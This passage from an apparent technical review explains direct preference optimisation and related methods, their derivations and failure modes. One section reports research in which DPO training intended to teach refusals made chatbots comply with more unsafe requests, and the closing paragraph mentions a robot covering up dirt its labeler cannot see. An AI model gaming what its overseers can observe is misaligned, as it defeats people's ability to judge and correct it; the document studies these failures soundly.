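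E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones.

The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable.

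### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO rests on the fact that the second stage has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Now define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

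The normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Putting this expression for r(y) into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π\* ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy has only two explanations for the blue sky, scattered light and reflections from the sea, and gives each with probability 0.5. Their rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, and β is 0.5. The weights are then 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5, so Z is about 4.19 and the best policy gives the right answer 88 per cent of the time.

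For a real language model, nobody can calculate Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z includes all of them. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log( π\*(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ) − β log( π\*(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ).

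In the example, this is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) − 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5) ≈ 1, which is the original difference in rewards.

The last step replaces π\* with the policy in training, π, and uses the result in the first stage's loss:

loss = −log logistic( β log( π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ) ).

The score of a response is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more probable it has become since training began. Scoring the two recorded responses requires only the probabilities that the two models give them. The developer doesn't need a reward model and doesn't have to generate any text during training.

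The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution and the rewards fit the labels equally well. In practice they can produce different policies, because the two-stage method applies its reward model to new responses that the policy generates during training, while DPO learns only from the recorded ones.

On each pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

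β × w × ( ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ),

which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is the probability that the policy's current scores give to the opposite choice. It starts at 0.5, and once the preferred response's score is 5 points higher it has fallen to 0.007, so training mostly leaves that pair alone. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight, and the model produced meaningless text. A log-probability has no lower limit, so nothing in the baseline stops it from pushing rejected responses down.

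### From regret to contrastive preference learning

DPO scores a response as a single action. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derived a similar loss for segments with many steps, which can start in different states. They began with the regret model, which fitted people's choices better than partial return in Knox and colleagues' experiments. In this model, a segment's score is the sum of the advantages of its actions:

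Pr(τ⁺ ≻ τ⁻) = logistic( Σ γᵗ A\*(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − Σ γᵗ A\*(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) ).

To replace the advantages with something the policy already contains, Hejna and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Here the agent maximises its reward plus α times its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp( Q\*(s, a)/α ). The normaliser for these probabilities is exp( V\*(s)/α ), so

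π\*(a | s) = exp( ( Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ) / α ) = exp( A\*(s, a) / α ).

Taking logarithms gives A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s). With α = 1, for example, a policy that drives right 70 per cent of the time and left 10 per cent of the time implies advantages of −0.36 and −2.30. Substituting this into the regret model gives the loss for contrastive preference learning (CPL):

loss = −log logistic( α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) ).

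If every segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state, V\* cancels just as Z did. Adding a penalty for diverging from a reference policy then turns CPL into DPO.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if labelers follow the regret model and the policy is flexible enough. They also prove that with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This second guarantee is weak because their proof uses α log π as the reward. By the same argument, an untrained policy that gives every action some probability is also optimal for some reward function.

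Adding entropy also slightly changes the meaning of regret. In Knox and colleagues' version, a perfect action has zero regret. In CPL's version, if two actions are equally good and the best policy takes each half the time, both have an advantage of −0.69α. Suppose one segment includes ten such choices and another, equally good, has only one sensible action at each step. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, CPL's model implies that a labeler would pick the second segment 67 per cent of the time, although there is no obvious reason to prefer it.

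### Results on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. They trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 of its attempts, and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. They then labeled pairs of segments by estimated regret, using an expert policy that always succeeded. One dataset contained 2,500 segments with every possible pair labeled, and the other contained 20,000 segments with 10,000 labels.

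The experiments compared CPL with a two-stage method and with plain imitation, which trained first on all the segments and then on only the preferred ones. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

| What the robot observes | Labels | Imitation | Two-stage method | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Every pair | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Positions | 10,000 pairs | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
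| Camera images | Every pair | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Camera images | 10,000 pairs | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL's lead was largest when there were many comparisons per segment and almost disappeared with images and fewer comparisons. Training CPL on images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and its networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. PPO averaged about 60 per cent on both datasets of positions, even though it could collect 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

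The labels came from the regret model, so these experiments don't show how CPL would do if people judged differently. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, on simulated robots that hop or walk. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, where the better two-stage method scored 88.6. On a walking dataset it scored only 48.3, against 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for that dataset may not follow the regret model, because one person made them using rules planned in advance.

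For this test, they used An and colleagues' code and preference classifier but replaced the distance-based loss with their own. The two methods performed similarly on the same four datasets.

| Dataset | An and colleagues (distance) | Hejna and colleagues (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium and expert data | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Walking, medium and expert data | 108.6 | 109.2 |
| Hopping, replay data | 73.2 | 72.4 |
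| Walking, replay data | 50.9 | 48.3 |

The choice between distance and log-probability apparently made little difference here. One likely reason is that robot policies often sample actions from a bell curve centred on one action. If its width is fixed, the log-probability of an action is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the centre. Such a policy also has the problem with the tree, because the curve can't peak on both the left and the right. A language model gives each token its own probability, so it doesn't have this limitation.

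### What the loss does with split labels

When labelers disagree about a pair, DPO's loss has a definite optimum. Suppose a share p of the labels prefers A to B. The loss is lowest when the logistic function of the difference in scores equals p, which means

π(A) / π(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β).

Hejna and colleagues derive the corresponding result for CPL, with α in place of β and no reference policy.

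If two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy and 70 per cent of the labels favour A, the optimal policy depends on the penalty strength β. At β = 1, the odds of it giving A rather than B are 7 to 3, which matches the labelers' split. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' work, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy would almost never give B even though 30 per cent of the labels favoured it.

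This follows from the penalised objective. A's reward is log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. Always answering A raises the average reward by about 0.42 over the reference policy, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At β = 1 the penalty of 0.69 outweighs the gain, so a compromise between the two policies is better. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07, well below the gain.

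| Share of labels for A | Odds of A at β = 1 | Odds of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

Wirth and colleagues' difference objective gives A a probability of 1 in every row. DPO with a weak penalty gives A a probability close to 1 when the majority is clear, but a lower one when the majority is narrow. β therefore controls how far the policy follows the majority, though developers may think of it only as a limit on how much the model changes.

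If all the labels favour A, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, whatever the penalty strength β, so there is no finite optimum. This is common in practice, since a pair with a single label is always unanimous. How far the ratio rises then depends on how flexible the policy is and when training stops, and β affects only how quickly the loss levels off.

### How the scores relate to probable behaviour

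The scores require different information.

| Method | Score of a trajectory | What the algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues' objective | Pr(τ \| π) | The environment's probabilities |
| Wilson and colleagues | Minus the distance from the policy's own trajectories | A simulator |
| An and colleagues | Minus the distance between recorded and chosen actions | Recorded states and actions |
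| DPO | β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | A reference policy |
| CPL | α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ \| sₜ) | Recorded states and actions |

None of the last four makes the preferred trajectory's probability the target. DPO raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and 70 per cent of the labels favour the first. At β = 1, the optimal policy still makes the rejected response 43 times as probable as the preferred one. The ratio has risen by exactly the amount that minimises the loss, but the policy does not comply with the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, the preferred response is about 48 times as probable as the rejected one.

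A loss that depends only on the ratio of two actions' probabilities also doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to other actions. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, there are three actions, and labelers compare only the first two, preferring each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy mostly takes the action that labelers never judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore follow An and colleagues in multiplying the rejected segment's score by λ. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

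Ratios solve one problem with the difference objective. With one label for A over B and five for B over C, B came first under the difference objective. In DPO, A can become far more probable than B while B becomes far more probable than C. The loss approaches its minimum only if both happen, so A comes first.

CPL's score also leaves out the environment's probabilities. This makes no difference for a language model, because adding a token always has the same result. For a robot, the omission lets the algorithm compare segments from common and rare starting states without favouring the common ones. But the algorithm can't correct for luck, so it relies on the labeler to judge the decision rather than the outcome.

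Suppose a tunnel leads to a cell beside the destination two times out of three and to a sheep the rest of the time. With the rewards of the delivery task, and the car four cells from its destination, the road returns 47 and the tunnel about 16 on average. A labeler who judged by regret would almost always choose the road. One who judged by the change in expected return would choose the tunnel 88 per cent of the time when the trip missed the sheep and never when it hit the sheep, or in 59 per cent of comparisons overall. With α = 0.1, CPL would then train the car to enter the tunnel about 34 times as often as it stays on the road. CPL has no reward model, but it still assumes that labelers judge by regret, and a two-stage method with the same assumption would draw the same wrong conclusion from these labels.

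DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry model, which places all responses in a single ranking. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, and each pair has the same number of labels. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy, just as it would if the labelers had no preferences.

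### Current use

DPO has become a standard way to train language models on comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training than the two-stage method. Much of the research from 2026 keeps the basic loss and changes how much each pair counts. Examples include Luo and colleagues' weights for unreliable labels and the reward-gap weights for combinatorial optimisation.

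Robotics researchers use direct methods mainly when they have recorded data but can't easily collect more. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, applies contrastive preference learning to tasks in which rewards are rare. Algorithms that estimate values from such data can overestimate them in situations the data hardly covers. The method avoids this problem by not estimating values.

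Hejna and colleagues suggested in 2023 that CPL could also train chatbots on whole conversations, in which each answer affects what the user asks next. They knew of no public dataset that compares whole conversations. They also noted that long segments need a lot of memory, for robots and chatbots alike, because the loss covers every step of both segments at once.

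## Why a lower training loss can give a less preferred policy

DPO's loss depends on the ratio between two probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 10 per cent each, and training lowers the first to 5 per cent and the second to 1 per cent. The preferred response is then five times as probable as the rejected one, and at β = 1 the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which may be better or worse than these two.

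### Likelihood displacement

Training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as a rewording of the preferred answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

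In the researchers' simplest experiment, the prompt gave a statement and the model output one token indicating whether it agreed. They first trained the model to output the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single pair, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

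| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

The largest fall in probability was harmless, because Llama's probability moved from "Yes" to other spellings of the same answer. Gemma's fall was much smaller, but some of the probability went to "yes", although both tokens in the pair meant no. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much harm it does. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to the number of training pairs, the length of the responses or the initial training on preferred answers. But it also occurred here with one pair, one-token responses and, in a further test, none of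 that initial training.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model represents words. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for every token. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden state, and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO pushes the hidden state toward the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

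Suppose each list has two entries, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how common it is as a short answer. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), the list for "Yes". If training adds (1, 1) to the hidden state and leaves the lists unchanged, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, the score of "No" stays the same and the score of "Never" falls by 2. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never" become 0.53, 0.46 and 0.004. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now answers "Yes" almost half the time.

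For longer responses, similar hidden states also matter. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each response, which gives H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one, and calculate

similarity score = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

They tested this score on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons between answers from different language models. They trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because almost all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them.

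### When training to refuse makes a model comply

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chatbots, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, to refuse unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model preferred refusals to other answers. The chatbots already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Nothing in the training encouraged helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

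The researchers then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred answers prevented the fall but produced a smaller improvement.

Filtering discards pairs, which costs little when a developer can generate more but a lot when people have to label them. It may also be unnecessary for general chat, where DPO often improves a model despite displacement. Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

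### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's score by a number f between 0 and 1, as An and colleagues did with their distances. Suppose both responses again start at 10 per cent. If the preferred response ends at 5 per cent and the rejected one at 1 per cent, the DPO loss is the same as if they end at 10 and 2 per cent, because the ratio is 5 in both cases. With f = 0.75 and β = 1, the margin is 1.03 in the first case and 1.21 in the second, so the loss is lower when the preferred response stays at 10 per cent.

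However, the model then separates the two responses less well. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of a single training step on UltraFeedback pairs. Compared with DPO, their change raised the preferred response's probability in 71.4 per cent of pairs but reduced the margin in 81.7 per cent. They therefore recommend values of f close to 1. The trade-off is hard to avoid when the two answers are nearly the same. In one of their examples, the main difference is that the preferred answer calls Dan "the protagonist" before saying that he took a coke from the cooler.

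Another remedy changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss can be derived from two problems. The usual one penalises changes to the probability of every response. The other penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses that appear in the comparisons. If t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, its penalty is proportional to t log t. This is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged.

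In the usual problem this is harmless, because probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one response's probability raises that of another response that the penalty also counts. In the second problem, the penalty ignores the responses whose probability rises. Pipano and colleagues prove that every compared response then has at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, provided some response outside the comparisons has a reward at least as high. This doesn't prove that training will find such a policy, but the loss alone can't rule it out.

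SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. Its loss is the same as DPO's except that it divides β by t for each response. If the preferred response loses half its probability, its β doubles, so the fall counts for more. In tests with Llama 3 8B, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Displacement occurs in reinforcement learning as well as in direct methods. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports it in a method that samples several answers to a question and scores each one relative to the others. As a model learned to use a search tool, its correct answers became less probable even while its average reward rose. This again happened because wrong answers had hidden states similar to those of correct ones.

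A fall in both probabilities can also be desirable, because if both answers are bad, the model should give neither. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comparison doesn't reveal whether both answers are good, both are bad or only one is good. It adds a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the preferred answer is, so that training separates the two further when the gap is large. The method had the highest average win rate among those the paper tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the gap only partly resolves the ambiguity, because a small gap can mean two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

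### When the policy can't express the labelers' scores

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability also changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can reverse a ranking even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

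In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C.

At the start θ is 0, and A, B and C are equally probable. Raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable, and lowering it does the opposite. The policy can't make both A and B more probable relative to C, although labelers prefer both of them to C.

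Suppose 90 per cent of the comparisons are between A and C, and each of the other two pairs makes up 5 per cent. Labelers pick A over C 73 per cent of the time. DPO can match this only by raising θ, which also makes B less probable. The comparisons that involve B tend to lower θ, but they are too few to have much effect. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.6. The table compares this with a dataset in which 90 per cent of the comparisons are between A and B, and with a two-stage method that has learned the rewards correctly.

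| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.6 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | −0.5 | 19% | 50% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage method | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The labelers have the same preferences in every row. DPO searches the scores the policy can express for those that best fit the comparisons, and it gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. The two-stage method's separate reward model can represent all three rewards. The method then chooses θ by the rewards of the responses the policy would give, so the mix of pairs no longer matters.

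Here the best response loses probability to a worse one, whereas likelihood displacement lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. A better training algorithm wouldn't help, because the policy with an average reward of 1.87 minimises the loss exactly.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each recorded response an extra number, δ, that training can adjust:

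loss = −log logistic( S(y⁺) − S(y⁻) + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) ) + penalty.

S is DPO's usual score. The δ values are meant to absorb the part of the labelers' preferences that the policy can't express, and the developer discards them after training. Without a penalty, the δ values alone could fit every label, and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty therefore discourages any set of δ values that would change the policy a two-stage method would choose.

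In the example, this means A and B must have the same δ, because θ moves probability between them, but C can have a different one. The δ values can then account for labelers' preference for both A and B over C, so θ only has to fit their preference for B over A. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at θ = −0.5 whatever the mix of pairs, so the average reward rises to 2.20. The policy moves in the right direction, but only half as far as with the two-stage method. Gopalan and colleagues' proof that the two methods agree applies when β is large and the policy stays close to where it started.

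Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4 per cent of the difficult exam questions in MMLU-Pro before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1 per cent after training on it with DPO, and 39.3 per cent after training on it with AuxDPO. Across three models and two benchmarks, AuxDPO beat DPO in every test, though another method beat AuxDPO in one. These results make AuxDPO promising, but they don't show how much of DPO's weakness comes from a policy that can't express the right scores, because AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by reducing the effect of mistaken labels.

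### Unanimous labels

In 2023, Azar and colleagues argued that a separate reward model gives some protection against ratios growing without limit when labels are unanimous, and that DPO lacks this protection. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they warned that the policy can end up always giving the same response, despite the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

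Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of beating a fixed policy's responses, minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. A win probability can't exceed 1, whereas the rewards implied by unanimous choices have no upper limit. The loss on one pair is

( log[ π(y⁺) / π(y⁻) ] − log[ π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻) ] − 1/(2τ) )².

This gives the ratio a target. With τ = 0.1, the loss is zero when training has multiplied the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by e⁵ ≈ 148, and it rises again if the ratio goes further. With the earlier 70 to 30 split between two equally likely responses, A ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as B, compared with 4,800 times under DPO with β = 0.1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small artificial experiment in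 which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

A fixed target can also be too low. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one. At zero loss, IPO with τ = 0.1 still leaves the rejected response almost seven times as probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the rejected response stays more probable whenever the reference policy favours it by more than the target corrects.

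*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that limiting a ratio of probabilities does not limit the probabilities themselves. Both responses can become a thousand times less likely without changing IPO's loss. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement when they used IPO instead of DPO.

### Responses outside the data

The comparisons may leave out most of the responses a model can generate. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can minimise DPO's loss and still give probability to nonsense. Starting from any policy that minimises the loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way without changing the loss.

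Training starts from a sensible model, which makes nonsense less likely, but training on one response can change the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response similar in meaning to it became more probable, while the rejected one became less probable. When they took a step on a whole set of pairs, many preferred responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to links in meaning between responses to different prompts. Razin and colleagues' experiments show that training on a single pair can be enough to cause this displacement, but other pairs may make it worse.

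Kim and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons in rounds. After each round, the current model writes new responses, a labeler compares them, and the model becomes the reference policy for the next round. If training has made a bad response more probable, the labeler is more likely to see it. The drawback is that labeling can no longer finish before training begins.

### Avoiding over-optimisation with a fixed dataset

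In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent over-optimisation without new labels. Over-optimisation here means that further training improves the fit to the comparisons but makes the model's own answers worse. They measured it by having a judge model compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. The version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the best one.

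The usual measure of how well data cover a policy π for one prompt is

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y),

where π_data(y) is the probability that a response in the dataset is y. Suppose there are two possible responses, and 99 per cent of the responses in the dataset are A. A policy that always gives A has a C of about 1, while one that always gives B has a C of 100. The known guarantee for DPO depends on the policy with the worst coverage, even if that policy is useless. A better guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy one would like to match. Earlier methods achieved this but needed to know π_data, or a policy close to it. Developers often don't, for example when proprietary models wrote the responses.

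Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate groups and trains a policy on each with a cautious version of DPO's loss. It then corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale, and weights each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it. Leaving out the correction, suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.01, and all give another response 0.3. The weights are 0.01 and 0.3, so if these are the only two responses, the system gives the second 97 per cent of the time. A response that looks good because of a few lucky comparisons is unlikely to have a high probability under every policy.

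In tests on UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table shows the best win rates against the original model, in per cent. The other two methods also guard against over-optimisation, but their guarantees require information about how the dataset's responses were produced.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with added imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
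| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response to every prompt. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The theorem therefore explains why caution helps, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to collect. No one has yet found a direct method with this kind of guarantee for general policies and an unknown data distribution. PEPO also generates answers more slowly and doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

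### A loss that does not measure win rate

Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, even if the current model writes new responses throughout training and the labels perfectly reflect people's preferences.

In one counterexample, labelers prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 60 per cent of the time, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The original model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to A, B and C. The table compares two trained policies at β = 1.

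| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% |

The second policy has the higher loss partly because its scores imply that labelers would choose B over C 97 per cent of the time, when they do so 60 per cent of the time. But this overconfidence improves its answers, because it hardly ever gives C, the worst response. The first policy also has a slightly larger Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so a smaller penalty doesn't explain its lower loss.

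The gap in win rate is small here, but the example shows why developers should not choose between versions of a model by their DPO loss. Zhang and Ranganath recommend measuring the win rate directly. Barla and colleagues' results support this, since the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons wasn't the best.

### Imitating only the preferred responses

A simpler method discards the rejected responses and trains the model to imitate the preferred ones. This avoids pushing any response down, but it limits how much the model can improve. For each response, let p̄ be its average probability of beating a response from the original model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if both responses in each pair come from the original model, a perfect imitator of the preferred ones has a win rate against it of

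½ + 2 × variance of p̄,

averaged over prompts.

Suppose a model gives a good answer and a bad answer half the time each, and labelers always prefer the good one. The preferred answer is bad only when both answers in a pair are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so the imitator gives the good answer 75 per cent of the time. With ties counted as half a win, the good answer beats the original model 75 per cent of the time and the bad answer beats it 25 per cent of the time. The imitator's win rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent. The theorem gives the same result, since p̄ is ¼ away from its average for both answers and the variance is 1/16. A model that always gave the good answer would win 75 per cent of the time.

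More data of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because the imitator already copies the preferred answers perfectly. A second round using pairs written by the imitator would help. Only one in 16 of those pairs would contain two bad answers, so the next model would give the good answer 94 per cent of the time and beat the original in 72 per cent of comparisons.

Imitation also helps only if the original model's answers differ in quality. If labelers like them all equally, the variance is zero and imitation achieves nothing. With a very large number of equally likely answers and a labeler who ranks them without error, the imitator's win rate is two thirds, though the best answer would win almost every time. Stricter selection raises this limit, for example to 80 per cent when the model imitates the best of four answers instead of the best of two.

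### When training for win rate does worse

Training a model directly to raise its win rate avoids both problems, since the objective is the score itself. Two-stage methods also do this if the Bradley–Terry model holds, apart from the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Zhang and Ranganath tested whether the advantage appears in practice, using Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two public sets of comparisons. To make the true preferences known, they trained a judge model, relabeled every comparison with it and used it to measure win rates.

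Imitation performed about as well as the theory predicted, and so did DPO when the penalty was strong. The two-stage method did much worse than predicted. To test whether an inaccurate reward model was the reason, the researchers also trained the policy on the judge's own preferences. The table shows the win rates on one of the datasets, in per cent.

| Preferences used in training | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
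|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| The judge itself | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |

Using the judge's preferences gave worse results than using an estimate of them at every penalty strength, and in two cases the trained model lost to the original more often than it won. If training had found the best policy each time, the judge's preferences would have done at least as well as the estimate, and a weaker penalty would never have lowered the win rate.

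Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the optimisation was failing. Across all their versions of win-rate training, runs with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate, whereas neither the penalty strength nor the source of the preferences reliably predicted win rate. They suggest repeating training with different random seeds, since a run can get stuck far from the optimum of even a good objective. By their account, imitation is the easiest of the three methods to optimise but the most limited in what it can achieve, the two-stage method is the hardest to optimise but the least limited, and DPO is in between. The experiments used one small model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, so a better optimiser could remove much of the two-stage method's disadvantage.

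## Whether labels record stable and informed preferences

Even a perfect optimiser can learn only what the labels contain. Every choice model assumes that the labeler prefers one of the two options, that the question elicits that preference, and that the labeler can see whatever the preference depends on. But someone comparing two greetings from a chatbot may not prefer either. Someone asked to pick the more "helpful" of two answers may have a clear favourite but understand "helpful" differently from the developer. Someone judging a robot vacuum cleaner by its camera feed may want a clean floor but be unable to see dirt the robot has covered up.

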